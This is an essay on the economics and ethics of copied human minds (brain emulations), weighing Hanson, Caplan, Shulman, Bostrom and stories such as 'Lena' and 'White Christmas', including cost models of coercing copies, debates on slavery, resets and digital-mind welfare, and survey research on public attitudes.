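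In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson later described the resulting wage as the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra persuades two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training share quickly shrinks as copies are added. If training a lawyer costs $500,000, a million copies have to earn back only 50 cents each.

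In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 people were competing for jobs. He doesn't think these workers would have to go hungry or feel pain, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain. But they would have to work most of the time to pay for their existence.

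### More output from poorer workers

This economy can be rich even though wages are low. Today, doubling all machines and buildings without adding workers would raise output by only about 26 percent, on the common textbook assumption that machines and buildings earn a third of all income. Doubling the workers too would double output, but raising and training a worker takes twenty years. Building computers to run emulations adds workers, so labor can grow as fast as everything else.

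Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that such an economy might double every month, compared with every 15 years now. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, called this Hanson's "single craziest claim" in Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Caplan expects zoning, regulation and shortages of raw materials to hinder such growth. Wages could collapse even if the economy grew more slowly, because they fall whenever people can copy workers faster than the demand for work grows.

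Most of the gains would go to whoever owns the hardware, the land and the loans. Hanson expects biological people with varied investments to get richer without working, while those who have only their labor to sell would need charity. He suggested in 1994 that governments could tax the copies and compensate the people who lose out. In a footnote he conceded that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

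### Workers who last an afternoon

An emulated worker who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a computer for all twenty-four. Hanson's remedy is the "spur", a copy that starts work fresh and ends, or retires to a much slower computer, when the task is done. A spur that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much computer time per working hour. If ordinary emulations worked twelve hours a day, which Hanson also considers likely, a spur would need half as much as they do. Many spurs would last only about an hour, and they would do most of the work.

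When a spur, a copy made for one short task, ends, its owner loses whatever it learned. The clay doubles in David Brin's *Kiln People* avoid that loss by returning their memories to the original person. Hanson thinks people would get used to ending as spurs and would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He may be right about those who choose it, since copies of people who don't mind ending would quickly fill an economy like this.

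Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to be copied from very few originals. In *The Age of Em*, copies of about 1,000 people earn most wages, while in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he spoke of "the best few hundred humans". Neither figure rests on data. He reasons that nobody will pay for the second-best tax accountant when the best one costs the same and is always available. In 1994 he made an exception for creative work, in which a million people with the same habits of thought would be at a disadvantage. In qntm's story "Lena", users of the emulated mind MMAcevedo reach the same conclusion when they judge his creativity exhausted.

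### What an hour of Acevedo's work costs

The figures in "Lena" are good enough for a small cost model. Let c be the cost of computing one subjective hour, d the duty cycle and r the work ratio. Only a fraction d × r of the hours that the operator pays for are working hours, so

cost of a working hour = c / (d × r)

For MMAcevedo, d is 0.994 and r is about 0.33, so the cost is c / 0.328, or 3.05c. Nearly all the extra cost comes from his rest, since a perfect duty cycle would lower the total only to 3.03c.

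A bit more stamina would be worth more to an employer than the near-perfect duty cycle that makes Acevedo famous. A newer image that works half the time (r = 0.50) becomes cheaper than MMAcevedo once its duty cycle exceeds 0.994 × 0.33 / 0.50, or about 66 percent. An operator could therefore use a third of the computing time to force such an upload to cooperate and still save money.

The duty cycle, d, can also be used to calculate how long the operators spend on his orientation. If they spend h hours on it before an assignment that lasts T hours, including rest, then d = T / (T + h), so h = T × (1 − d) / d. An instance doing menial work lasts 200 to 400 hours, so h is between 1.2 and 2.4 hours. That seems about enough time to tell him it is 2033, apologize for his original's absence and explain a warehouse drone. For an image that stays docile for 2,000 hours, the break-even duty cycle of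 66 percent allows about 1,050 hours, or six weeks, of coercion before each assignment.

An owner who breaks an upload's will, saves it and then duplicates the saved version pays for the coercion only once. If the coercion takes K hours and N duplicates each run for T hours, a working hour costs (c / r) × (1 + K / (N × T)). The table sets K to 4,900 hours, the time Greta's copy spends in isolation in "White Christmas", T to 400 hours and the work ratio r to 0.50.

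| Duplicates of the broken copy | Coercion per duplicate | Cost of a working hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 hours | 26.5c |
| 10 | 490 hours | 4.45c |
| 24 | 204 hours | 3.02c |
| 100 | 49 hours | 2.25c |
| 10,000 | half an hour | 2.00c |

Matt Trent's method is very expensive for one short-lived worker, but with 24 duplicates it does better than MMAcevedo. The table leaves out any damage from the coercion that would shorten the runs, which favors his method.

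Copying also removes the financial reason to limit cruelty. A million instances of MMAcevedo, each running for 400 hours, do 132 million hours of work. Raising the share of time they spend working from 33% to 50% would save the cost of about 1.05 hours of running time per hour of work. The owner could therefore spend about 138 million subjective hours, or 15,800 years, finding and applying a treatment that made the workers rest less, and still break even.

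Hanson's spurs would be cheaper than any of this. The operators could save MMAcevedo just after his orientation, run him for an eight-hour shift, delete him before he reached the point of revolt, and start again from the saved file. A working hour would then cost about c, or 1.3c if they repeated the 2.4-hour orientation every time. So for any job he can do without remembering the previous day, such as driving a truck, giving him rest wastes money.

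### Would copied workers be slaves?

Hanson's lawyer chooses whether to make copies of herself and keeps what they earn beyond their living expenses, while Acevedo's copies don't get to decide anything. Hanson and Caplan argued in 2016 about which arrangement would be more common.

Caplan thought Hanson's world was far too pleasant. He asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and threaten them with pain and death. He later argued that the law won't protect emulations because most people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human. In his view, the creators of emulations will decide whose brain to copy and what conditions the copy wakes up in, and they will choose docile people and set the conditions to suit themselves.

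Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that historical slave owners often mixed threats with rewards because they didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have had to kill nine tenths of his workforce. An employer of copies, in Caplan's argument, can find out exactly how much to demand by running a few dozen test copies under life-or-death pressure, then order all the others to match the result or suffer for it.

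Caplan concluded that most emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality." He doesn't believe they would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans get rich and nobody gets hurt.

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that he had never claimed emulations wouldn't be slaves, but saw no good reason to expect that most would be. He then read up on the economics of slavery and summarized it in *The Future of Slavery*. He found that owners exercised total control and used pain freely mostly in work like rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Domestic servants and skilled workers usually had more freedom, were rarely whipped and could keep some of what they earned. Other owners let slaves choose their own work and collected a debt or a share of their income, or sold them their freedom. Because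 emulations would mostly do complex jobs, he expects the milder arrangements to pay better, and ordinary debt can achieve much the same without slavery.

Caplan answered that research on motivating workers is about people who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution and built the bomb quickly. The example is weak because the leading scientists also received cars, country houses and medals. An Econlib reader offered a small counterexample. He had employed a prisoner on work release, whom he could have sent back to jail simply by asking, and the man became more productive when he later worked for the reader as a free man.

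The test copies don't settle the matter either, because they only show how much a frightened person can produce when the employer can measure the product. An employer can count parcels or check a sum, but may not notice a flaw in a frightened engineer's bridge design. Caplan's method is therefore strongest for routine work, where Hanson admits that pain can be effective. qntm's "Lena" partly supports both economists. The public in the story has as little effective sympathy for uploads as Caplan predicts, but MMAcevedo responds poorly to "red motivation" and works best when he thinks he is among friends.

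In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that employers would value docility highly only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would be a reason to prefer free workers. He added that the most productive people today aren't especially docile. But an employer of copies needs to find only one person who is both brilliant and obedient, even if he is right about the average.

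Hanson also argues that slavery is barely profitable when free workers earn hardly more than they cost to keep. One reader of his blog gave the example of an emulation that earns 0.1 percent more than its running costs, so that an owner who spends that surplus on guarding it makes nothing. But Hanson estimates that wages could be up to four times the hardware cost, in which case an owner could take three quarters of the wage. His argument is weakest for the first emulations, because slavery would be most profitable while there are few of them and each can earn a human salary.

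Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans will destroy the brain, the first people scanned will either be volunteers who expect decent treatment or victims of murder. Successful people at the peak of their careers, he reasons, wouldn't volunteer for slavery. Acevedo didn't either, but he was treated well only until other people got hold of the file. Hanson concedes that if the law allows slavery and "even one productive em is enslaved", copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. The number of jobs slaves do more cheaply would then matter far more than the number of people willing to be slaves.

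Robin Hanson's use of history has problems too. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent of the population in the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Bradley Hansen, 2016) corrects this figure, giving a range from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that credit market failures might explain why Southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, though he thought it more likely that total control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. That leaves the productivity of total control as the explanation, which fits Caplan's view, at least for plantation work.

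Caplan's argument depends on the law leaving copies unprotected, and Hanson's depends on most work being too complex to extract by threats. Even if Hanson is right, only the copies in complex jobs would be protected. A legal ban would protect more of them, though Hanson warns that a ban is hard to enforce when anybody can hide a worker in a computer. In 1994 he thought that treating emulations as property would be unwise because segregated and exploited groups tend to revolt.

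### Loyalty by deletion

An owner who worries about revolt could delete workers before they have time to turn against him. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a version of this in which the workers approve. Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly and finding the moment when it works best, well rested and not yet bored. For each short task, its managers start a copy from that moment and delete it afterward. He thinks this could multiply output several times over.

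Copying can also produce loyal workers. Managers put copies of a saved mind through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly, until they know what that mind will do. They then use only fresh copies of it and delete each one before experience can change its values. They can also test teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep the one that performs best.

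Most people would try to escape from such a job. Shulman argues that the few who wouldn't will take over. Copies bid against each other for computers until wages barely cover the rent, so a group with even a modest advantage can outbid everyone else for the computers they need to exist. He calls such a group a superorganism. Its members might accept deletion because, like Parfit, they think identity isn't what matters, or because they would die for a cause as a soldier might. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teleportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

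In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that a group which keeps deleting its members loses what they learn. Copies that adapt to different jobs get better at them, and it may be impossible to merge their minds again. He also doubts that workers need to share values, since property and contracts already let strangers cooperate. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can't earn enough to support itself.

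The objection about learning is a good one for research jobs, and it is why Gerry Reich, in "The Cookie Monster", has to give each new Rob Lusk the previous one's results. But Hanson expects spurs to do most of the labor in his economy, and they forget everything too. His contracts have the same weakness as the one Ines signed, because the copy who has to end is in a different position from the woman who agreed. Shulman's method avoids that problem by testing people first and choosing those who still agree when their turn comes.

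Testing minds for loyalty and deleting each copy before it changes would work almost as well on people who had agreed to nothing. The same tests could identify a mind that doesn't notice it is a copy, such as MMAcevedo in qntm's "Lena", and deleting each copy after an hour would keep it from finding out. Shulman is more concerned about governments. A state could run one loyal police officer for every resident, replacing each with a fresh copy before it develops doubts. This could keep dangerous weapons under control or make a tyranny permanent.

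### Gogols

Hannu Rajaniemi's novel *The Quantum Thief* (2010) and its two sequels are set centuries after copied minds became ordinary machinery. The characters call an uploaded mind a gogol. HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (37)* (2022) traces the name to *Dead Souls*, Nikolai Gogol's 1842 novel, in which a swindler buys dead serfs who are still on the tax register so that he can borrow money against them. The name suits uploaded minds because they, like the serfs, can be valuable to an owner without being alive.

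In *The Quantum Thief*, the strongest power in the inner solar system is the Sobornost, a collective that wants to upload every mind. Its rulers, the Founders, are a handful of people who have copied themselves into armies of millions, according to Strange Horizons. Hockings's *Review of The Quantum Thief* compares the gogols, as the copied minds are called, to Hanson's ems. The resemblance is close, since in both cases copies of a few people fill nearly all the positions. But the Founders gained their dominance by conquest, whereas Hanson's top few hundred would be copied because they were good at their jobs.

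The Founders also face the problem Shulman describes of trusting their own copies. Gwern, in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, explains that passwords and keys can't prove identity when thieves can copy a mind. A Founder therefore proves who he is with a memory of whatever he wants most, and anyone who still wants the same thing counts as the same person. This requires that none of them ever change. The copies within each family are loyal to one another, but the families still quarrel.

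Copies do not always get along, either. The hero, a thief named Jean le Flambeur, begins the first book in a prison full of his own copies. They have to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

Rajaniemi's gogol pirates steal the minds of ordinary citizens with rare skills, such as chocolatiers, in Reimer's example. Hanson had warned in 1994 that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions "tortured into working as slaves". He suggested that nervous emulations might prefer robot bodies with skulls that self-destruct when anyone breaks in. His wage argument implies that theft is more likely because a thief doesn't have to pay for training, but also less attractive because a chocolatier whose copies work for next to nothing isn't worth stealing. Rajaniemi's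 pirates can make a living because their victims are still scarce.

### Why use a whole mind?

Economists and novelists assume that somebody would want to run a human mind to do a job. In 2016 a reader at Econlib asked whether anyone really expected the best taxi driver in the world to be emulated to run a self-driving car. He thought ordinary software would be cheaper for that and nearly everything else. Another reader said that researchers would study the best copies until they understood what made them intelligent, and then leave out the parts that made them human.

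The cost model strengthens the objection. An ordinary program needs no orientation and no rest, so d and r are both 1, and its c is far smaller because it doesn't have to imitate billions of neurons. Even if MMAcevedo worked without a break, the program would be more efficient at any job it can do. MMAcevedo's one advantage is that he already exists and costs nothing to copy, which could matter for odd jobs too small to justify writing a program.

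Hanson responded that programs can't do most jobs. He told io9 that people have automated work for centuries and still spend far more on hiring humans than on renting machines. Artificial intelligence researchers had told him that their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years, which suggested that the rest would take two to four centuries. He also assumed that engineers could copy a brain long before they understood it well enough to remove the parts an employer doesn't need.

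The second assumption is still reasonable, but the forecast was badly wrong. Computers already do much of the office work that he assigned to emulations, while the Allen Institute expects that simulating a human being will take a few more decades. If that order holds, computers will already be doing most of those jobs when emulations arrive. Rajaniemi protects his gogols from this competition with a ban. SelfAwarePatterns' *A darker vision of the post singularity* (2015) reports that artificial minds with no human original, which the characters call dragons, are too dangerous to use. It adds that Rajaniemi described this as a plot device to keep the characters human.

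Chris Moriarty's novel *Ghost Spin* (2013) offers a different reason to prefer people. In a passage quoted by Strange Horizons, a character argues that profit comes only from human labor, because an employer can pay people less than their work is worth, whereas "You can't cheat a machine." This fits the model in one way, since lies and threats can raise a mind's d and r but can't get more out of a processor. But cheating a worker only narrows the gap with a machine that never needed rest. And once every competitor can cheat copies of the same man, the savings go to customers rather than to profit.

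Many of the jobs in the stories don't need a mind. Greta's copy adjusts the heating and the toast, which ordinary software could do just as well from a record of Greta's preferences. MMAcevedo's warehouse work and the exam grading in "The Cookie Monster" don't need a mind either. In *Moon*, Lunar Industries could probably have let GERTY drive the harvesters.

Other owners need a person. Dorchin wants to know how people in Tylerton will react to an advertisement, and with a simplified model of them he would have to guess at the effects of whatever it left out. The police in "White Christmas" need what Joe knows, and the dating app in "Hang the DJ" has to test whether two particular people would rebel. Robert Daly wanted his starship's crew to know what he was doing to them, so he didn't use ordinary game characters, who would have obeyed him at once.

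## What the stories imply about the welfare of digital minds

Robert Daly wanted people he could humiliate, and "USS Callister" works only if the audience agrees that he got them. The writers of these stories rarely argue that it is wrong to mistreat a copy. They show a copy who thinks and feels as the original did, have somebody hurt her, and leave the audience to object. Written out for "White Christmas", the argument has four premises:

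1. The copy's simulated brain works in the same way as Greta's.
2. Anything that works in the same way as Greta's brain has the same inner life, whatever its material.
3. If two beings have the same inner life, harm to one matters as much as the same harm to the other.
4. It would be very wrong to shut Greta in an empty room for six months to make her run a house.

It follows that doing this to her copy is very wrong too.

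Premise 1 is a matter of engineering. A company with a real copy would have to test whether it was perfect, which a writer can just stipulate. The premise fails for Nanette Cole, since DNA holds no memories, and it is doubtful for the smallest versions of MMAcevedo, which have lost most or all of Acevedo's memories. Such copies might still suffer, but nobody could infer that from what the original would have felt.

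Anyone who thinks experience requires living tissue will reject premise 2. Caviola (2025) notes in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that only 33 percent of philosophers endorse functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on its material. Some of the others still think a machine could be conscious. According to the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Tom McClelland thinks both camps make an unsupported assumption. Believers in machine consciousness assume that the right software is enough, while skeptics assume that the same software on a chip would run without awareness.

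Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* supports premise 3, the moral premise, with a test under which two versions of your brain would deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. Greta's copy passes because she believes she is Greta until Matt tells her otherwise. But a copy that felt nothing would also insist that it was Greta, so the test persuades only someone who already accepts premise 2.

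*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* holds that deliberate design doesn't reduce a being's moral status. It therefore rejects a possible objection to premise 3, that the copy counts for less because somebody manufactured her. It adds that people should avoid actions that will hurt someone who doesn't exist yet. That would apply to anyone who sells a brain scan knowing that the buyer will harm the copy made from it.

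Few people would deny premise 4, though the two cases differ in some ways. If Greta disappeared for six months, her family would suffer too, whereas nobody misses the copy. But the copy is worse off in another way, because it never gets to go home.

### The actor's face

Oona Chaplin plays both Greta and her copy, so viewers accept the copy as a person before anyone asks whether it is one. According to this objection, the episode gives no support for premise 2, and viewers accept it because of the casting.

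Greta has much less evidence, since she sees only an egg-shaped device in her kitchen. Her toast would have been the same if the manufacturer had filled the device with a program that only imitated distress. The audience knows the distress is real because the camera goes into the white room, where no customer could go.

People who get only a description are much harder to convince. In a study by Ali Ladak and Caviola, participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a friendly colleague named Emma, who turns out to be an AI. The researchers told them that experts unanimously agreed Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70 percent thought an ant had more of an inner life than Emma. Other participants read that she was a digital replica of a human with all the brain capacities that make people sentient, roughly what Greta's copy is. Her average rating rose only to the ant's level, and giving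 her a lifelike robot body had about the same effect.

A separate study got a less extreme result. It described a "digital human" with exactly the same capacity for suffering as a biological one, but participants credited it with about half as much sentience. In both studies the researchers stipulated something close to premise 2, and many participants wouldn't accept it. Television audiences seem to accept it easily, which is some evidence that the actor is what persuades them. But imagining a video call for a survey is also much less immersive than watching an hour of television.

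Readers' horror at "Lena" is harder to explain this way, because no actor plays the copy and the narrator often calls it "it". Readers must be imagining the copy's inner life themselves.

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that storytellers choose events because they make a good story, so a film can't show that its events are likely. Yet even when people know that *The Terminator* is fiction, it still shapes which possibilities they consider. By the same reasoning, "Lena" is no evidence that courts would refuse to protect Acevedo, or that a real emulation that reported discomfort would feel any.

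But a story can show what would follow if its premises were true. Kavka's case of the couple who sell their future child is also invented, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Viewers of "White Christmas" are meant to suppose that the copy feels what Greta would feel, and then to see whether it matters to them that she is software. Their answer is evidence about premise 3 but not premise 2. It is better evidence when the story makes it easy to disagree, as in "Lena", whose narrator has no sympathy for the copy.

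### Do two identical runs count twice?

Greta has one copy, but an owner with several could run two from the same image with the same inputs, so that they had the same thoughts at the same time. If both were in pain, it isn't obvious whether there would be two pains or one pain running on two machines.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical conscious states would have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is that there would be only one experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so we couldn't object to the copying on that ground. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, because torturing someone doesn't become acceptable when an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

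The universe may also be infinite. In that case, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already, so if Unification is true, nobody could ever cause a new pain. This argument is less decisive than it seems, because an infinite universe is a problem for Duplication too. If the amount of pain is already infinite, one more instance doesn't increase the total. But under Duplication, the torturer has at least caused an experience that wouldn't otherwise have occurred.

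Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine our reason to trust measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers get a reading of 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our own reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once however many observers have them, as Unification holds, the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

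Bostrom then asks when a second experience would begin. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise while it runs a mind, then sliding insulation between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, current blocked in one half would flow through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond to changes independently, and Bostrom argues that there would then be two minds. If only a large part of the circuitry has an independent double, only part of the experience occurs twice. He concludes that the number of identical experiences can be fractional.

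Suppose Greta's household computer ran the copy on two separate processors in case one failed. If Duplication is true, she would then have two miserable assistants instead of one. A machine that doubled each small component and merged the signals after every step would be nearly as reliable but would contain only one mind.

Accepting Unification, which counts identical experiences only once, makes little difference to the total amount of experience in "Lena". Instances of MMAcevedo can have identical experiences only until they start different jobs. At a duty cycle of 99.4 percent, the orientation before the job takes up 0.6 percent of the running time. Even if every orientation were identical, Unification would remove only about 900 million of the 152 billion subjective years.

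### Is a reset a death?

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation destroyed in an accident and restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. He calls such losses "partial deaths" and says they seem less bad.

Resetting a copy after a short period does seem more like amnesia than death. A patient who can't remember the day of an operation hasn't died, and the people of Tylerton seem to lose a day in much the same way. But if an owner runs a copy for thirty years, during which she makes friends and changes her mind about most things, and then restores her to the first morning, few people would call the loss amnesia. On Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters, a reset can fall anywhere between amnesia and death, depending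 on how much of the person it removes.

An owner who deletes a copy on Friday could restart her from an image saved on Monday. If a reset is a kind of amnesia, the restart saves her life, though she loses four days of memory. If it is a death, the restart does nothing for her and creates someone very similar. Most of us would probably want the restart if we were the Friday copy, but would want it much less if the image were thirty years old.

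A deletion should probably count as irreversible if nothing can bring back what the deleted copy had become, and usually nothing can. The owner might argue that no deletion is irreversible while he keeps the image, but by that standard MMAcevedo has never died, no matter how many of its instances people have deleted.

None of this affects the pain before a reset. If Dorchin had punished Swanson, Swanson would still have spent June 15 in pain. Forgetting would only spare him the memory and leave him unable to complain to Dorchin about it.

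### Workers who enjoy it

A copied mind might feel no pain and love its job. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building such workers, in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2012). He imagines a machine that can make any kind of person, including one whose deepest wish is to do laundry. He argues that this person would find laundry fulfilling and be no less free than anyone else, since nobody chooses their own basic desires; ours come from genes and upbringing.

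*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* gives Petersen some support. One of its principles is that a creator who can choose between possible beings has a reason to pick the one whose life will be most worth living. So a company that plans to start a digital person to sort parcels should apparently start the one who will enjoy the work most.

In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if we create a being with the moral standing of a human, it should be able to appreciate its own worth and reconsider the values we gave it. One of their examples is a conscious space probe designed to die happily in the sun for a small scientific gain. The probe's delight worries them because a being that understood its own value wouldn't give up its life for so little.

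Their objection allows more than it first seems to, since someone who likes sorting parcels and would stop if the work began to harm him can still respect himself. It is much stronger against Shulman's loyal workers, who approve of their own deletion at the end of each task. Shulman could answer that people honor soldiers who die for a cause, but armies don't usually choose their causes according to which recruits they can most easily sacrifice.

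Petersen's laundry lover never wanted to do anything else, but an edited copy of Acevedo, like those in "Masterpiece", may remember a life spent caring about neurology and find that he now cares only about parcels. If someone edits the file before it runs, no running mind goes through the change, and the original loses nothing. The copy would still have grounds to say that somebody took his values away, if the editor had left him able to care about the loss.

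Choosing a willing person avoids that problem, but the unedited MMAcevedo still doesn't meet Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard. He has plenty of self-respect, since he believes he is a valued partner in important research. But he can't judge whether the work is worth doing, because the operators lie to him. If they told him the truth, he might be willing to do much less of it.

### Proposed protections

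*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) starts with animals because researchers will probably emulate mice long before people. It proposes assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treating it accordingly. A laboratory that would give a mouse painkillers should therefore give the emulated mouse a simulated equivalent. The same rule would give Greta's copy the protections Greta has, even if premise 2 remained unsettled.

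Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also asks whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society. Such a right would have barred Matt from imposing even the first three weeks, whether or not the copy felt their full length. It would also give the operators in "Lena" a reason not to run Acevedo at a hundred times real speed, which is too fast for him to telephone anyone.

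Assuming the most has drawbacks if the copies feel nothing. Caviola's examples include spending money that could have helped people or animals, and making rules against "overworking" machines that can't be tired. McClelland similarly worries about treating "what's effectively a toaster" as conscious while people harm real conscious beings on a huge scale. But ignoring the feelings of copies that do have them could do much more harm, because an owner can run millions of copies at once. For something as close to a person as Greta's copy, Sandberg's caution seems wiser.

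Millions of protected copies would create another difficulty. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Simply maximizing total welfare would then mean giving these minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under a compromise in which digital minds got 99.99 percent of a vastly richer world and humans got the rest, total welfare would be only slightly lower, and humans could still be much better off than they are today.

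*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper conflates minds that each benefit more than a human with minds that are merely numerous. The copies in these stories are the second kind. Acevedo's copy is no more capable of happiness than Acevedo was, but ten million instances running at a hundred times human speed live as many subjective years as a billion people over the same period. Protecting each copy from torture would burden only the copies' owners, but giving each one a vote would let whoever had the most computers win every election.

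Other proposals, such as Ziesche and Yampolskiy's paper *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (2019), start from the idea of harm. The novelist Charles Stross wrote about the criminal side in a 2022 blog post, "Crimes against Transhumanity".

Stross had written about the politics of uploads long before, in "Lobsters", a 2001 story that became the first chapter of *Accelerando* (2005). A freelance inventor named Manfred Macx gets calls from uploaded spiny lobsters, speaking with a Russian accent, who want to defect and get away from humans. He finds them a place running an entrepreneur's automated factories in space. He argues that people should take the lobsters' rights seriously because uploaded humans will come next, and the treatment of the lobsters will set the precedent. He is just as worried about a plan to guide bombs with uploaded kittens, each waking repeatedly to chase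 a target it has been tricked into wanting.

The precedent for the lobsters' status is a business deal, since no court rules on it. They get asylum in return for work because somebody needs a crew. Still, they asked to leave and somebody let them, which never happens for Acevedo's copies. By the third chapter, Stross has them thriving on an asteroid mining project, and Manfred has moved into the politics of AI emancipation. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 has since recognized living lobsters as sentient, so under Sandberg's rule an uploaded one would get the benefit of the doubt.

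### Do stories change what people think?

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed US adults about AI since 2021. It defines AI broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains, though probably few respondents have those in mind. In the latest published wave, from late 2024, 17 percent of 1,099 adults thought sentient AI already exists, 45 percent thought it doesn't, and 38 percent weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

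Among those with an opinion, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. People who support a ban may still care about such minds. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that in the 2021 wave, 75 percent said sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 48 percent would include them in the moral circle. Someone who had read "Lena" might well support a ban and also believe that sentient AIs would deserve respect.

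In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found that people who called themselves science fiction fans were more concerned about how AIs are treated and more likely to support a bill of rights for sentient AIs. This correlation doesn't show whether reading science fiction made fans more sympathetic or whether sympathetic people tend to enjoy it. The survey's question about exposure doesn't help settle this, because it combines stories and films with news, product descriptions and journal papers.

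Three other studies come closer, though only the second and third are experiments:

| Study | What participants saw or did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Laakasuo and colleagues | A short story about a scientist who uploads himself | Approval of his decision |
| *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* | Descriptions of a fictional AI assistant, Corion | Moral consideration and other reactions |
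| Allen and Caviola | A game in which hurting a chatbot earned money | Belief that it could suffer; willingness to hurt it |

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people the same story, in which a scientist has tiny robots replace his neurons one at a time, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who didn't believe in an afterlife gave his decision an average approval of 4.58, and believers gave it 3.91. Since everyone read the story, the study can't show whether reading it affected their views. The researchers also had the body die in the story so that readers wouldn't think about two copies of the same mind, a situation that most of the stories about copied workers explore.

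*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied what people read in four experiments with 2,702 participants. Describing an AI called Corion as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did. So a short text can change people's answers, at least while they fill in a questionnaire. But the texts described Corion and had little in common with a plot.

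In the third study, a chatbot built on GPT-4 begged participants to stop whenever they hurt it. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. They hurt it in about 1.8 of 3 rounds, or more than half the time. Caviola presents this as reluctance because they could have earned more by always hurting it. Many who held back said that hurting it was just wrong or showed bad character. A story might therefore change how people behave toward copies without convincing them that copies feel anything.

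There seems to be no published experiment in which people read "Lena" or watched "White Christmas" and then answered questions about copied minds. One wouldn't be hard to run, since *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) already has suitable questions, such as whether it is wrong to exploit a robot for personal gain. That study measured 600 people's concern for humanlike robots after a video of a lifelike avatar. To test the casting objection too, researchers could show some people Greta's copy with the actress's face and give others the same dialogue as plain text, then question everyone again a month later. According to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026), the Sentience Institute is now studying the effects of stories about AI.

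## Reading the stories as allegories of gig work and language models

In January 2022, a year after publishing "Lena", qntm wrote an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading" to correct how people were reading the story. He argued that the story is worrying because people already have the appetites that drive it, not because of the question of whether an upload is a human being or should have rights.

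### Workers behind an interface

qntm wrote that in "Lena," "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API." An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands one program uses to get something from another. A business that gets its labor this way sends a request and receives a result. It no longer sees the workers as people, so it can ignore pensions, weekends and bathroom breaks, which it had always regarded as costs. In "Lena," it doesn't pay wages either. qntm called this realistic because it was already happening, and gave the example of Uber, whose drivers work for an algorithm, which works for the company's executives.

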